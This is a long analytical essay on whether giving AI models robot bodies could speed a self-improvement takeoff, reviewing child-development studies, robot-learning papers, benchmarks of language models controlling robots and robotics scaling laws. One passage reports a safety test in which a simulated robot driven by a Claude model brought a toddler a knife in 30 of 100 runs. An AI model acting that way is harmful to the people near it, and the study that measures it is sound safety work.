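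Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 children and adolescents aged 6 to 18 with spinal muscular atrophy, 45 of their healthy siblings, and 59 healthy children from other families. The patients had an average IQ of 109.6 on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, compared with a population norm of 100. The adolescent patients had higher verbal scores than the healthy comparison group. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a systematic review, adds that the three types of the disease did not differ. This comparison is the most telling because the 20 children with type III had learned to walk and the 58 with type II never had.

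The sample has a weakness. Of 261 patients the researchers could have tested, 128 had died, most of them with type I, and the survivors may not have been typical. More recent results for type I are also much less reassuring, as these groups from the review by Gnazzo and colleagues show:

| Children tested | Drug or gene treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 96 with types I to III, average age 11 | None | Average IQ 109.6 |
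| 22 with type I, median age 5 | None | Median IQ 120, range 100 to 130 |
| 57 with types II and III, average age 9 | 95 percent of them | 83 percent normal or above average, 3 percent with mild intellectual disability |
| 41 with type I, median age just under 3 | All | Median score 85, range 55 to 120 |
| 20 with type I, average age 3 | All | 11 below 85, 3 above 115 |

Treated children with type I do worse than untreated ones, most likely because the new treatments keep alive severely ill children who would once have died before anyone could test them. There are three possible explanations for the low scores. The disease may harm thinking directly, since the missing protein also matters in the brain. The tests may understate the children's ability, since many require a child to speak, draw or point against the clock, which is harder with weak muscles. Or the children's thinking may have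 developed less because they could not explore, as the second premise would predict. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* leaves open whether the cause is brain damage or lack of exploration.

Some results do favor the third explanation. In one experiment, 12 children with type I matched pictures, letters and numbers by looking at them, so weak hands could not affect their scores. They were still slower and less accurate than healthy children. Patients with types II and III also tend to have somewhat weaker working memory and slower processing, but not weaker verbal ability. The findings in adults conflict. *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* reports better planning and self-control in patients with weaker bodies, while another study in the review linked worse movement to worse performance on tests of these skills.

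I don't expect a clear answer from a disease that affects both the muscles and the brain. Still, a child can go through life without taking a step and reach normal or high intelligence, so walking is not necessary for it. These children could see, hear and feel, and other people talked to them, carried them around and brought them things, so we can learn little from these results about a mind with no senses.

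### From growing brains to trained networks

Together, the studies support a modest version of the second premise. An animal's own movements clearly shape how it perceives depth and direction, and starting to move around improves a baby's understanding of space. The effect on general intelligence is smaller and harder to find, and attention, conversation and other people's help can make up for much of what is lost without movement.

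Even the modest version may not carry over to AI. A kitten's visual system develops during the weeks when it first sees, and deprivation then can hold back that development. An artificial network has no such period, because engineers can resume its training at any time. Evolution has also prepared a baby's brain to learn from crawling, a preparation that language models lack. The bigger difference is how much information each starts with. A nine-month-old can't read, so crawling across a room is one of the few ways it can find out what is there. A language model has already been trained on descriptions of millions of rooms, so one more room adds proportionally less.

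The comparison could also understate what a body would do for a machine, because a thousand robots could pool what they learned from falling, while a baby learns from only one body. But nearly all of these studies compare a normal amount of movement with too little. They show that deprivation can hold a young animal back, not that extra movement pushes anyone above the normal range, and infants who take 14,000 steps a day grow up to be ordinary adults.

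None of the studies found gains that kept speeding up, either. The closest to a self-improvement loop is in Adolph's data, where better walkers chose to walk more and so practiced more. That loop soon levels off, because a toddler has limited waking hours and walking can only improve so much. The treadmill infants gained about three months' head start on a skill the other infants also learned, and a child who walks early still has the same brain for learning the next skill.

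## What robots learn by moving

Roboticists can test the second premise more directly than psychologists can, because they can copy a neural network, train one copy on movement, and compare the two. A team at Stanford University has also put a robot on a treadmill.

### A humanoid on a treadmill

In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained ToddlerBot, a small humanoid 56 centimeters tall that weighs 3.4 kilograms. A robot arm holds it by the shoulders with four elastic ropes while it walks on a treadmill, and a sensor on the arm measures the pull on the ropes. The arm prevents falls, gives less support as training goes on, and lifts the robot back up when it tips over, so the robot can practice with very little human help.

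Most of the learning happens before the robot touches the belt. The team uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward, and adjusts its network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It starts in simulation, where a virtual robot can fall over thousands of times at no cost. But real motors and floors never quite match the computed ones, so a skill learned in simulation usually gets worse on a real robot. Engineers call this loss the sim-to-real gap, and the treadmill practice is meant to close it. The training has three stages:

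1. The team trains a walking network in 1,000 simulated worlds with different physics. Friction, for example, varies fourfold between them. A second network turns each world's physics into a list of 1,024 numbers, called z, which adjusts how the walking network behaves.
2. Nobody knows the right z for the real world. The team therefore freezes the walking network and searches for a single z that works well across all the simulated worlds.
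3. The real robot starts walking with that z. The walking network stays frozen, and practice changes only z, with the help of a separate network that estimates future reward.

The numbers in z scale and shift signals inside the walking network. The network replaces a signal h with γh + β, where γ and β depend on z. Tuning z therefore adjusts the network's behavior without redesigning it.

The reward for walking is

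r = exp(−100(v − v_target)²),

where v is the robot's speed in meters per second. A robot on a treadmill stays in one place, so a tracking camera would record a speed of almost zero. The team uses the speed of the belt instead. A controller speeds the belt up or slows it down according to the pull on the ropes and the tilt of the robot's torso, so that the belt keeps pace with the robot. The reward is 1 when the speed is exactly right, 0.78 when it is off by 5 centimeters a second, and 0.37 when it is off by 10.

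Twenty minutes of real practice made the robot walk twice as fast and more steadily. In a test at 0.15 meters a second, the arm measured a vertical force of about 1 newton, compared with 3.7 newtons for the same network without the practice. The robot weighs about 33 newtons. It still walked slowly because the team capped the belt at 0.24 meters a second, only slightly faster than the belt in the trial with infants who had Down syndrome.

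The practice works quickly partly because it changes little of the robot's walking network. When the researchers let training change the whole network, the robot improved at first, but its walking soon collapsed.

This loop stops at better walking. The reward is highest when the robot matches the target speed, so it can't increase after that. The walking network receives a speed command, a timing signal, its own last action, and measurements of the robot's joints and torso. It has no camera, can't read, and outputs only target positions for the joints. A better z doesn't make the next z easier to find, because the learning method is the same after 20 minutes as it was before.

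In the same laboratory setup, the robot also learned to swing from the ropes by pumping its legs, in 15 minutes and without simulation. The team wrote a new reward for this task, based on how strongly the robot pulled on the arm as it swung, and trained a new network from scratch. One limitation Hu and colleagues list is that people still have to design and tune the training schedule for each task.

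But a network this narrow had no chance of taking over AI research, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about the second premise. A fairer test needs a model that already has general knowledge and could connect it to what its body does.

### Robots that practice a job

A robot control model, also called a vision-language-action model, is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and fine-tune it (train it further) on recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

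A model trained this way only imitates. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, added practice. The robot attempts a job, and a person records whether it succeeded and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. If an action brings success closer than that network predicted, it is labeled "Advantage: positive" in the training data. When the robot is later used, its instructions include the same label, and the model produces the kind of action that received that label in training.

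Practice more than doubled the robot's hourly output at making espresso and folding mixed laundry, and roughly halved its failures at both. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of practice, with 300 attempts in each, raised hourly output by 50 percent. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data, and output fell after the first round before doubling after the second.

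This resembles a self-improvement loop in that a better robot collects better examples for the next round. But the engineers start each round from the same original model, because they found that this kept it from drifting. Only the collection of attempts grows, so the model that begins round two is no better at learning than the one that began round one. Amin and colleagues think that continuing from the latest version might also work. The robot improves at only one job, and people still have to label the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

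Newer work has transferred learned skills between jobs and between robot bodies. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained one model on recordings from many robots, including failures and attempts by models that had practiced a single job. Each recording is labeled for speed and quality, so the model can learn from a clumsy attempt without copying it. It matched the single-job models on tasks involving laundry, espresso and boxes. It also folded T-shirts on a robot for which the team had collected no folding data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it succeeded 80 percent of the time, about as often as experienced human operators did when they first tried the task on that robot.

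That is real transfer, and much broader than anything in the kitten experiments, where learning did not pass from one eye to the other. It is less clear how far it extends. The same model could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer until a person talked it through the steps. The company considers its success with coaching a new combination of old skills, because the company's own data included only two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer. The Decoder points out that a public dataset used in training also shows a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task.

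*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that robot control models with broad earlier training retain old tasks well when they learn new ones in sequence. A robot could plausibly build up a long list of skills this way.

Even so, specialization remains common. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), Physical Intelligence offers its latest models to customers who then fine-tune them for their own applications. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) describes a system for training robot control models in which reinforcement learning produces a separate model for each simulated task. All the transfer in these experiments is also between physical skills. A robot that folds shirts on an unfamiliar arm has become better at folding shirts, but the second premise requires it to become better at something like programming.

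### Bodies that make learning faster

An older Stanford experiment comes closer to a loop, because learning got faster. Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021) describes simulated creatures called unimals, each with a round head and a varying arrangement of jointed limbs. A run began with 576 unimals that had the same kind of network and learning method, and differed only in their bodies.

Each unimal learned to cross flat or hilly ground, and some also had to push a block to a target. Each then competed against three others, and the winner produced one offspring with a single change to its limbs or joints. The offspring inherited the body but had to learn everything from the beginning. After about 10 generations, the most successful bodies learned the same task in half the time their earliest ancestors needed.

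Halving the learning time in 10 generations means learning became about 7 percent faster per generation. There is little reason to expect that rate to continue or to apply to learning in general, as it would have to for the compounding growth a takeoff requires. The improvement was in the limbs, and it helped because a well-built body is easier to control. A better arrangement of legs doesn't help with a task that doesn't involve legs. Each run also took a lot of computation, because it involved training 4,000 different bodies.

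The experiment does support the earlier point about variety. The researchers took the best bodies from each environment and trained them on eight new tasks, such as handling a ball or pushing a box up a slope. Bodies that had evolved on hilly ground did better than those from flat ground, and those that had also pushed blocks did best. But all eight tasks were physical, so the experiment could not have detected gains in other kinds of ability.

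### Does robot training make a model smarter?

If movement raises general ability, a vision-language model should score higher on tests of language, vision and reasoning after robot training. Engineers usually find the opposite, and they call it catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys ability at an old one. Three teams measured it before proposing remedies: Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*; Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*; and Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*. These are some of the scores they report for models trained in the usual ways:

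| Source | What the test asks | Score before robot training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | College-level questions with images | 35.0 | 26.3 |
| Hancock and colleagues | Questions about text in photographs | 42.5 | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether an object is in a picture | 88.87 | 0.04 |
| Aissi and colleagues | General questions about photographs | 53.8 | 8.2 |
| Aissi and colleagues | Spatial questions in a robot's surroundings | 21.7 | 0 |

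The last row fits the second premise least well. If learning to move taught a model something general about space, we would expect to see it in the model's answers to spatial questions about a robot's surroundings.

But the zeros probably make the loss look worse than it is. The test of whether an object is in a picture takes yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 0.04 suggests that the model has stopped giving usable answers, though it may still detect the objects. *LangForce* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a standard robot control model could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even about plain text. These scores are therefore as much evidence of a crude training method as they are about movement. To find out what movement adds, we need models that can still answer questions after learning to move.

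One way to try to preserve a model's general ability is to mix ordinary picture questions into the robot training. Yu and colleagues tried equal amounts of each, and general ability still fell steeply. Their solution is to keep two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other learns to move, drawing on the frozen copy's interpretation of the scene.

Aissi and colleagues repair a model after its robot training. They subtract the original network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, from those of the robot control model. They then split the difference in each layer into separate directions of change and decide how much of each to keep:

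θ_merged = θ_original + Σ α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Here θ stands for the weights in one layer. Each term σ_k u_k v_kᵀ is one direction of change, and α_k runs from 0, which discards it, to 1, which keeps all of it. The method searches for values of α that preserve both language and movement. It raised the score on general questions from 8.2 to 48.7, while average success on three sets of simulated robot tasks fell from 91 to 90 percent. On a related model, a plain average of the old and new weights scored 21.7 on the questions and failed every robot task.

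This shows that one network can have both kinds of skill, but not that one improves the other, because 48.7 is still below the 53.8 that the model scored before any robot training. The repaired model's score on the spatial questions was also lower than the original, at 17.3 compared with 21.7.

Hancock and colleagues avoid most of the damage in the first place by writing movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". The robot data then resemble what the model learned from originally, and small changes to the network are enough. The trained model kept more than 85 percent of its original performance. On 12 tests of vision and language, its score fell on nine and rose on three:

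| Test | Original model | Movements written as text | Movements written in rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, reasoning about images | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| MME, a broad test of vision and reasoning | 1182.3 | 1391.7 | 1082.2 |
| ChartQA, questions about charts | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| RealWorldQA, questions about real-world scenes | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

The gains in the first three rows are unlikely to be the positive transfer that the premise predicts. All three disappeared in the version in the last column, for which the team used the same recordings but replaced the digits in the movement commands with symbols the model rarely uses. The robot moved in exactly the same way in both sets of data, so the gains must have depended on how the team wrote the movements down. It would also be odd if moving a robot arm made a model better at reading charts and worse at questions about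 real-world scenes.

These experiments share a weakness as tests of the premise. The models learned from recordings of robots that people were steering, so, like the carried kittens, they did not learn from their own actions.

*SIMA 2* (2025) comes closer, although its bodies exist only in video games and other virtual worlds. Google DeepMind took a small version of its Gemini model and trained it to play with a keyboard and mouse, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The training worked. Without it, the same Gemini model completed only 3.2 percent of the tasks, whereas *SIMA 2* approaches human success rates in the games it trained on. The team also measured programming, mathematics and science, the abilities that matter most for a self-improvement loop. The table gives the change in score relative to the original model:

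| Test | After imitating players | After its own practice as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

During its own practice, the model regained some of its lost score in mathematics but lost more in programming and science, and all three scores stayed below where they started. *SIMA 2* calls the losses modest, which is fair for an agent that plays games but less so for one meant to do AI research. The practice stage also rewarded correct answers to questions about the game, so the partial recovery in mathematics may not have come from acting in the game.

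In another experiment, the agent practiced in a game it had never trained on, with Gemini instead of people judging its attempts. Gemini scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the results. Over several rounds, its scores passed 50, the threshold for success, across a fixed set of tasks, and on some tasks it beat recordings of human players. In a fuller version of the experiment, Gemini also sets the tasks. This removes much of the human labor that Physical Intelligence's robots still need. But it relies on a general model that can already tell good play from bad, and the practice improves the agent's play without improving Gemini's ability to judge it.

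None of these results looks like the release of an overhang, since the models' general scores mostly fell after they gained experience controlling a body. But the models in the first two tables are small, at 3 to 12 billion weights, and a frontier model with a real body and months of its own experience might respond differently. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would give one copy of a frontier model that experience and a second copy the same amount of extra training on text, then compare the two on programming and mathematics.

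### Transfer in the other direction

The clearest gains come from teaching a model to reason about the physical world before it controls anything. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) describes a model trained to understand scenes and plan physical tasks. Its scores on seven general vision tests stayed close to its base model's, with increases on two, which covered college-level questions and school science. This is the closest result here to a gain in general ability from embodied training, but the model had no large-scale training on robot actions, so the gain can't be attributed to movement. When the team added a small network for producing movements and fine-tuned the result, it completed 97.3 percent of a set of simulated robot tasks. The best comparison model, which had trained on large amounts of robot action data, completed 97.1 percent.

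*MultihopSpatial* (2026) found transfer in the same direction with a simpler method. It trained a model on multi-step questions about where things are. The model improved on five other tests of spatial reasoning and was a better starting point for a robot control model.

Keeping general knowledge intact helps robots too. For one of Yu and colleagues' models, adding the frozen copy raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.5 to 58.4 percent. In Hancock and colleagues' experiments, a real robot arm could often follow instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, although its robot training included none of these languages. The team also asked it to pick up whatever lay above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data. It succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 30 percent for the version trained with rare symbols.

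Transfer from text, code and simulation to robot bodies matters for a takeoff because an AI that first became very capable without a body might need little practice to use one well. It could then quickly put robots to work.

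## What changes when an able AI model is given a robot body

The overhang argument is the strongest argument for an embodied takeoff. A frontier model can explain friction, leverage and how to carry a full cup across a room, but it has never tested any of this in the physical world. If that experience is all it lacks, a few weeks of movement would improve the model more than another library's worth of text.

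If this is right, a model should improve greatly soon after it gets a body. A model that knows more should improve more, because it has more unused ability to release. Some of the improvement should also appear in work unrelated to the body, such as programming, because gains limited to physical tasks would do little for a self-improvement loop.

That last prediction depends on the difference between ability, which is how well a model does the tasks it can attempt, and reach, which is the range of tasks it can attempt. Someone who learns to drive can take a job two towns away but is no better at the job. Likewise, a gain in reach can be sudden, valuable and even dangerous, but it doesn't make an AI better at AI research. To tell which has increased, researchers could take the robot away and check whether the model does its old work better than before.

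### Language models on wheels

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) let language models drive a small wheeled robot around an office. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real workplaces. The robot's own software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance, and the model chose from simple commands, such as driving forward, turning, taking a photo or sending a message, so the test measured judgment more than motor skill.

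The errand was to bring someone butter. The team also tested five parts of the errand separately, and each model had five attempts at each task. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, with the same commands and no prior knowledge of the building. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
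| Find the packages by the door | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 0 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Do the whole errand | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 27 | 95 |

The people's scores show that the robot was good enough for the job. Controlling the robot did not quickly close the models' 55-point gap with people, which a defender of embodiment could attribute to people's lifelong experience of having bodies. When Claude Opus 4.1 wanted a better view of a paper bag, it turned too far, turned back too far, and gave up because it was lost. Models also drove toward stairs until the team told them that the robot had wheels. One approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning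 to people and drove off the edge.

Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google DeepMind trained to reason about the physical world, scored lower than the general Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 8 successes in 30 attempts against 12. A difference that small could easily be chance. Sharrock and colleagues also suspect from its response times that Gemini ER 1.5 may be based on a smaller model. The result doesn't suggest that embodied training releases hidden ability, and it is only weak evidence that such training does harm.

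### A robot dog, less than a year later

Those models are all from 2025, and newer ones are much better with robots. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. Only four of them could use Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had already tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the job alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot.

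In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks to do without human help. It took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team helped by an older Claude model had needed 181 minutes, and the other team 361. Opus 4.7 was therefore about 19 times as fast as the faster human team.

Opus 4.7 still could not bring back the ball. It moved the robot dog into position behind the ball but controlled the push badly. The human teams' programs had also failed at this. People steering by hand managed it with some practice, because they could see the ball drift off course and adjust.

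The increase in speed came from writing code, which language models already did well and could now do for the dog. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they attribute the improvement to much more general scaling.

### Several bodies and four kinds of control

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from five companies on a wider range of bodies. The simplest were simulated machines, such as a pendulum that has to stay upright. The team also invented a pinball-like game so at least one task would be new to every model. The harder bodies were a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, a simulated humanoid with 29, and a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. Some models also drove a real robot dog.

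The models controlled these bodies in four ways:

| What the model does | Result |
|---|---|
| Sets forces or movements itself, step by step | The best model completed 5.5 percent of the kitchen tasks |
| Writes a program that drives the robot | Several models balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which the team counts as stable |
| Trains a small network to drive the robot | On the simple machines, nearly all models did worse this way than by writing a program |
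| Directs a controller that others have trained | All models did far better in the kitchen, and the best scored 54 out of 100 on walking and navigation |

No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Scores rose from one generation to the next. On a composite of most of the tests, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.389. But a model's score depended as much on the robot and the kind of control as on the model. This is what we would expect if a body mainly changes what a model can act on.

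In the kitchen, the ready-made controller was MolmoAct, a robot control model, and the language model could accept, edit or replace each movement it proposed. Every language model paired with MolmoAct did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview reduced performance more than some weaker models did because it overruled MolmoAct too often. The team then set three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them. Its general knowledge helped most on tasks that MolmoAct's training had not covered.

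The simulations also make the models look more capable than they are. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 decisions a second, and the models could make at most about 0.4, so the team paused the simulated world while waiting for each decision. The Galbot Team (2026) did the same with a newer OpenAI model in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 requests to the model at about 40 seconds each, or about two hours and 46 minutes of waiting.

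Models controlling the real robot dog could not pause the world around it. Berman and colleagues asked models to walk it once around an office corridor using only its camera, and all of them failed. They missed turnings or continued as if they had turned a corner when they had not. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast made the robot charge at its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it.

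A body can also make a model's existing knowledge harder to use. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Still, the results conflict with the overhang argument, which predicts that contact with the world will make a model's knowledge easier to use.

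### Gains that looked sudden

Some gains in robot control have been large and abrupt, as we would expect from the overhang argument. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a test in which AI models write software for a drone that must find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs split the job into five parts, including mapping the rooms, finding the drone's position and recognizing the person. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a baseline set by people working with AI on every part except mapping, where the best models reached only about 47 percent of the baseline. Because of Fable 5's poor map, the real drone mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it.

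Anthropic calls mapping "the missing piece" and expects success on the whole job to come suddenly once a model can do it. The arithmetic is simple. If all five parts have to work, and their chances of working are independent, the chance of overall success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

Suppose a job needs five parts to work, and four of them work 90 percent of the time but the fifth only 10 percent. The whole job succeeds about 7 percent of the time. Raising the fifth part to 90 percent lifts that to 59 percent, a ninefold gain. Someone who saw only the overall success rate would think the AI had made a leap, although the other four parts had been improving for a year or more.

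Overhangs do exist, at least on this scale. But the drone already has a body, and what it lacks is mapping software. Much the same is true of the robot arm in the simulated kitchen. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on the camera image to read the distance to an object, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent.

Better control software had a similar effect on real robot arms. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports an experiment in which Robocurve, an independent robotics evaluator, had GPT-6 Astra try to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at a median of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, at a median of four minutes.

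Even when a model learns by acting, it may be limited by something other than the lack of a body. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on unfamiliar games that it had to work out by playing. It scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the setup also preserved its earlier reasoning. On 96 percent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. Better memory produced this large gain by letting the model use ability it already had.

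### Which way the influence runs

GPT-6 Astra is also the best evidence on whether general progress improves robot control or the reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented it in September 2026 as a general model, with record results in computer use, software engineering and science. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the model's skill at 3D modeling made people wonder whether it could control robots. Robocurve found that Astra put a block into a bowl in 95 percent of attempts, compared with 5 percent for Claude Fable 5.

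Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, with 50 attempts at each. They did not train it for the robot, and no other network translated its decisions into movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of attempts on average, more than any of the 40 specialized robot models on the public leaderboard, the best of which averaged 19.3 percent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 percent. Astra had some advantage over the specialized models because it received a written description of each task and they did not.

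Astra's strengths were uneven, as Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at a task that involved solving an equation, while every specialized model scored zero. It built a tower of blocks in 2 percent of attempts, compared with 79 percent for the best specialized model. On a real robot it seemed to understand the tasks better than it carried them out, and the team stopped testing after unsafe movements damaged equipment.

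The jump from 0.9 to 22.5 percent is the kind the overhang argument describes, but it happened between two models, before Zhang and colleagues gave either of them a robot. They can't rule out that OpenAI included robot recordings in Astra's training. Even so, these results fit best with general ability carrying over to robot control.

Some roboticists think that physical data produce general skills of their own. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding Robots that its latest model shows "very hard to ignore levels of generalization" from physical data. In one test, the company asked the model to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, and the model removed the paper first without being told to. The next day, Robocurve showed that Claude Opus 5, a general model, could do this too, although it took seven minutes and a specialized model takes seven seconds.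 Florence may be right that physical data teach a model to cope with new physical situations, but that would not amount to making it better at mathematics or programming. Scores in those subjects mostly fell when researchers trained models to act.

### Experience without retraining

None of the robot experiments in this section retrained the language model on its experience with the robot. Its weights stayed fixed, so without the robot and its notes it would be the same model as before. The experiments could therefore show that a robot body extends what a model can do, but not that it lastingly improves the model's own abilities. Training a frontier model on months of its own movements might have an effect that these experiments could not detect.

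The models could still learn during a session, because a language model can use the text and images in its context. If a little contact with the world were enough to connect a model's knowledge, some sign of that should appear during a session. Berman and colleagues looked for such a sign and found mostly short-range learning. On the simple machines, newer Claude models usually started no better than older ones but improved more over repeated attempts. In the kitchen, the team deleted most of the earlier steps in each attempt from the models' context, and only one model did significantly worse, so the models had evidently been relying on the last few steps.

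Practice also had limited benefits. In one task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out all the robot's movements in advance. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, and weaker models caught up after more runs. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. They had learned the hallway route without getting better at planning routes in general.

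Zhang and colleagues secretly reversed the directions in which Astra's commands moved the arms, and it still picked up the object in 4 of 8 attempts. In one of these, its output included a note that it had had forward and back the wrong way around. This is learning from feedback, though it lasted only as long as the attempt. Showing Astra an example of the task beforehand lowered its success rate from 22.9 percent to 17.9 percent with pictures and to 12.9 percent with a written version.

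Another test lets models keep their notes and code from practice, but nothing else. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (late November 2026), nine models each had five practice runs at ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, then faced ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 and played the toy piano perfectly. With a separate controller keeping the robot balanced, all nine models could walk it to a goal without disturbing the packages around it. But no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they got only five dishes into the dishwasher.

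*VICTR* (2026) proposes taking this further by giving a model like Astra a growing record of its own attempts, marked as successes or failures. It calls this "recursive self-improvement from in-context experience". *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes early projects of this kind, including one that gives Astra a lasting memory of its interactions. With this approach, the record would improve while the model stayed the same, so the gains would stop once the record held everything the model could use. To go further, engineers would have to train the next model on the record, and robots would have to supply enough new experience to make the training worthwhile.

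## How fast movement can supply experience

The argument's third premise is that feedback from movement arrives fast enough and that its benefits do not fade. Physics limits how fast it can arrive. A cup that slips off a kitchen counter takes about 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, however fast the robot thinks. A robot can move faster, but doing so takes much more force. Covering the same distance in half the time takes four times the acceleration, and therefore four times the force. Covering it in a tenth of the time takes a hundred times the force, which would break most objects the robot might pick up.

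Robots can speed up somewhat within these limits. The robotics company Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model folds a cardboard box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, so it can make almost three times as many attempts in an hour. But a robot can't speed up by that much many times over without tearing the box. "One minute of data takes one minute of real time," the researcher Tidd says in CSIRO's *Teaching robots*.

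In practice it takes longer because robots break down. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen, who run a robotics startup, point out in *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* that a robot has hundreds of moving parts and stops when any one fails. If 300 parts each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, the whole robot works only 74 percent of the time.

### The learning curve

How much this matters depends on how much experience a robot needs. In many kinds of machine learning, error falls as data accumulate along a curve of the form

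E = k·D^(−a),

where E is the error, D is the amount of data, k sets the starting level, and the exponent a measures how much extra data helps. Halving the error means multiplying the data by 2^(1/a).

As an illustration, suppose that a is 0.3, so that halving the error takes about ten times as much data. A robot that ran day and night without breaking down would collect 8,760 hours of data a year. The table starts with 1,000 hours of data and compares one such robot with a fleet of 1,000 that pool what they collect:

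| Total data | Error compared with the start | Time for one robot | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | One half | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 100,000 hours | One quarter | 11 years | 4 days |
| 1 million hours | One eighth | 114 years | 6 weeks |
| 10 million hours | One sixteenth | 1,141 years | 14 months |

A hard takeoff requires each round of improvement to be quick, and in the classic version each round is quicker than the last. On this curve, each halving takes about ten times as long as the one before.

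Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for real exponents in 327 research papers. They fitted a separate curve to each set of results that gave success rates for at least three amounts of data. The next table converts some of their exponents into the amount of data needed to halve the error. Its last row is a figure they quote for language models.

| What the curve measures | Exponent a | Data needed to halve the error | Time for one robot, starting from 1,000 hours |
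|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at robot tasks, median of all studies | 0.217 | 24 times | 2.7 years |
| Failure at familiar tasks, mean | 0.389 | 6 times | 7 months |
| Failure at unfamiliar tasks, mean | 0.155 | 88 times | 10 years |
| Failure on real robots, mean | 0.357 | 7 times | 8 months |
| Error in predicting text | 0.076 | 9,000 times | Not applicable |

The row for unfamiliar tasks matters most, because an AI on its way past human ability would have to handle tasks it had never practiced. But the studies typically covered only a tenfold range of data, and their best success rates averaged 67 percent, so these curves are a poor guide to performance far beyond that range.

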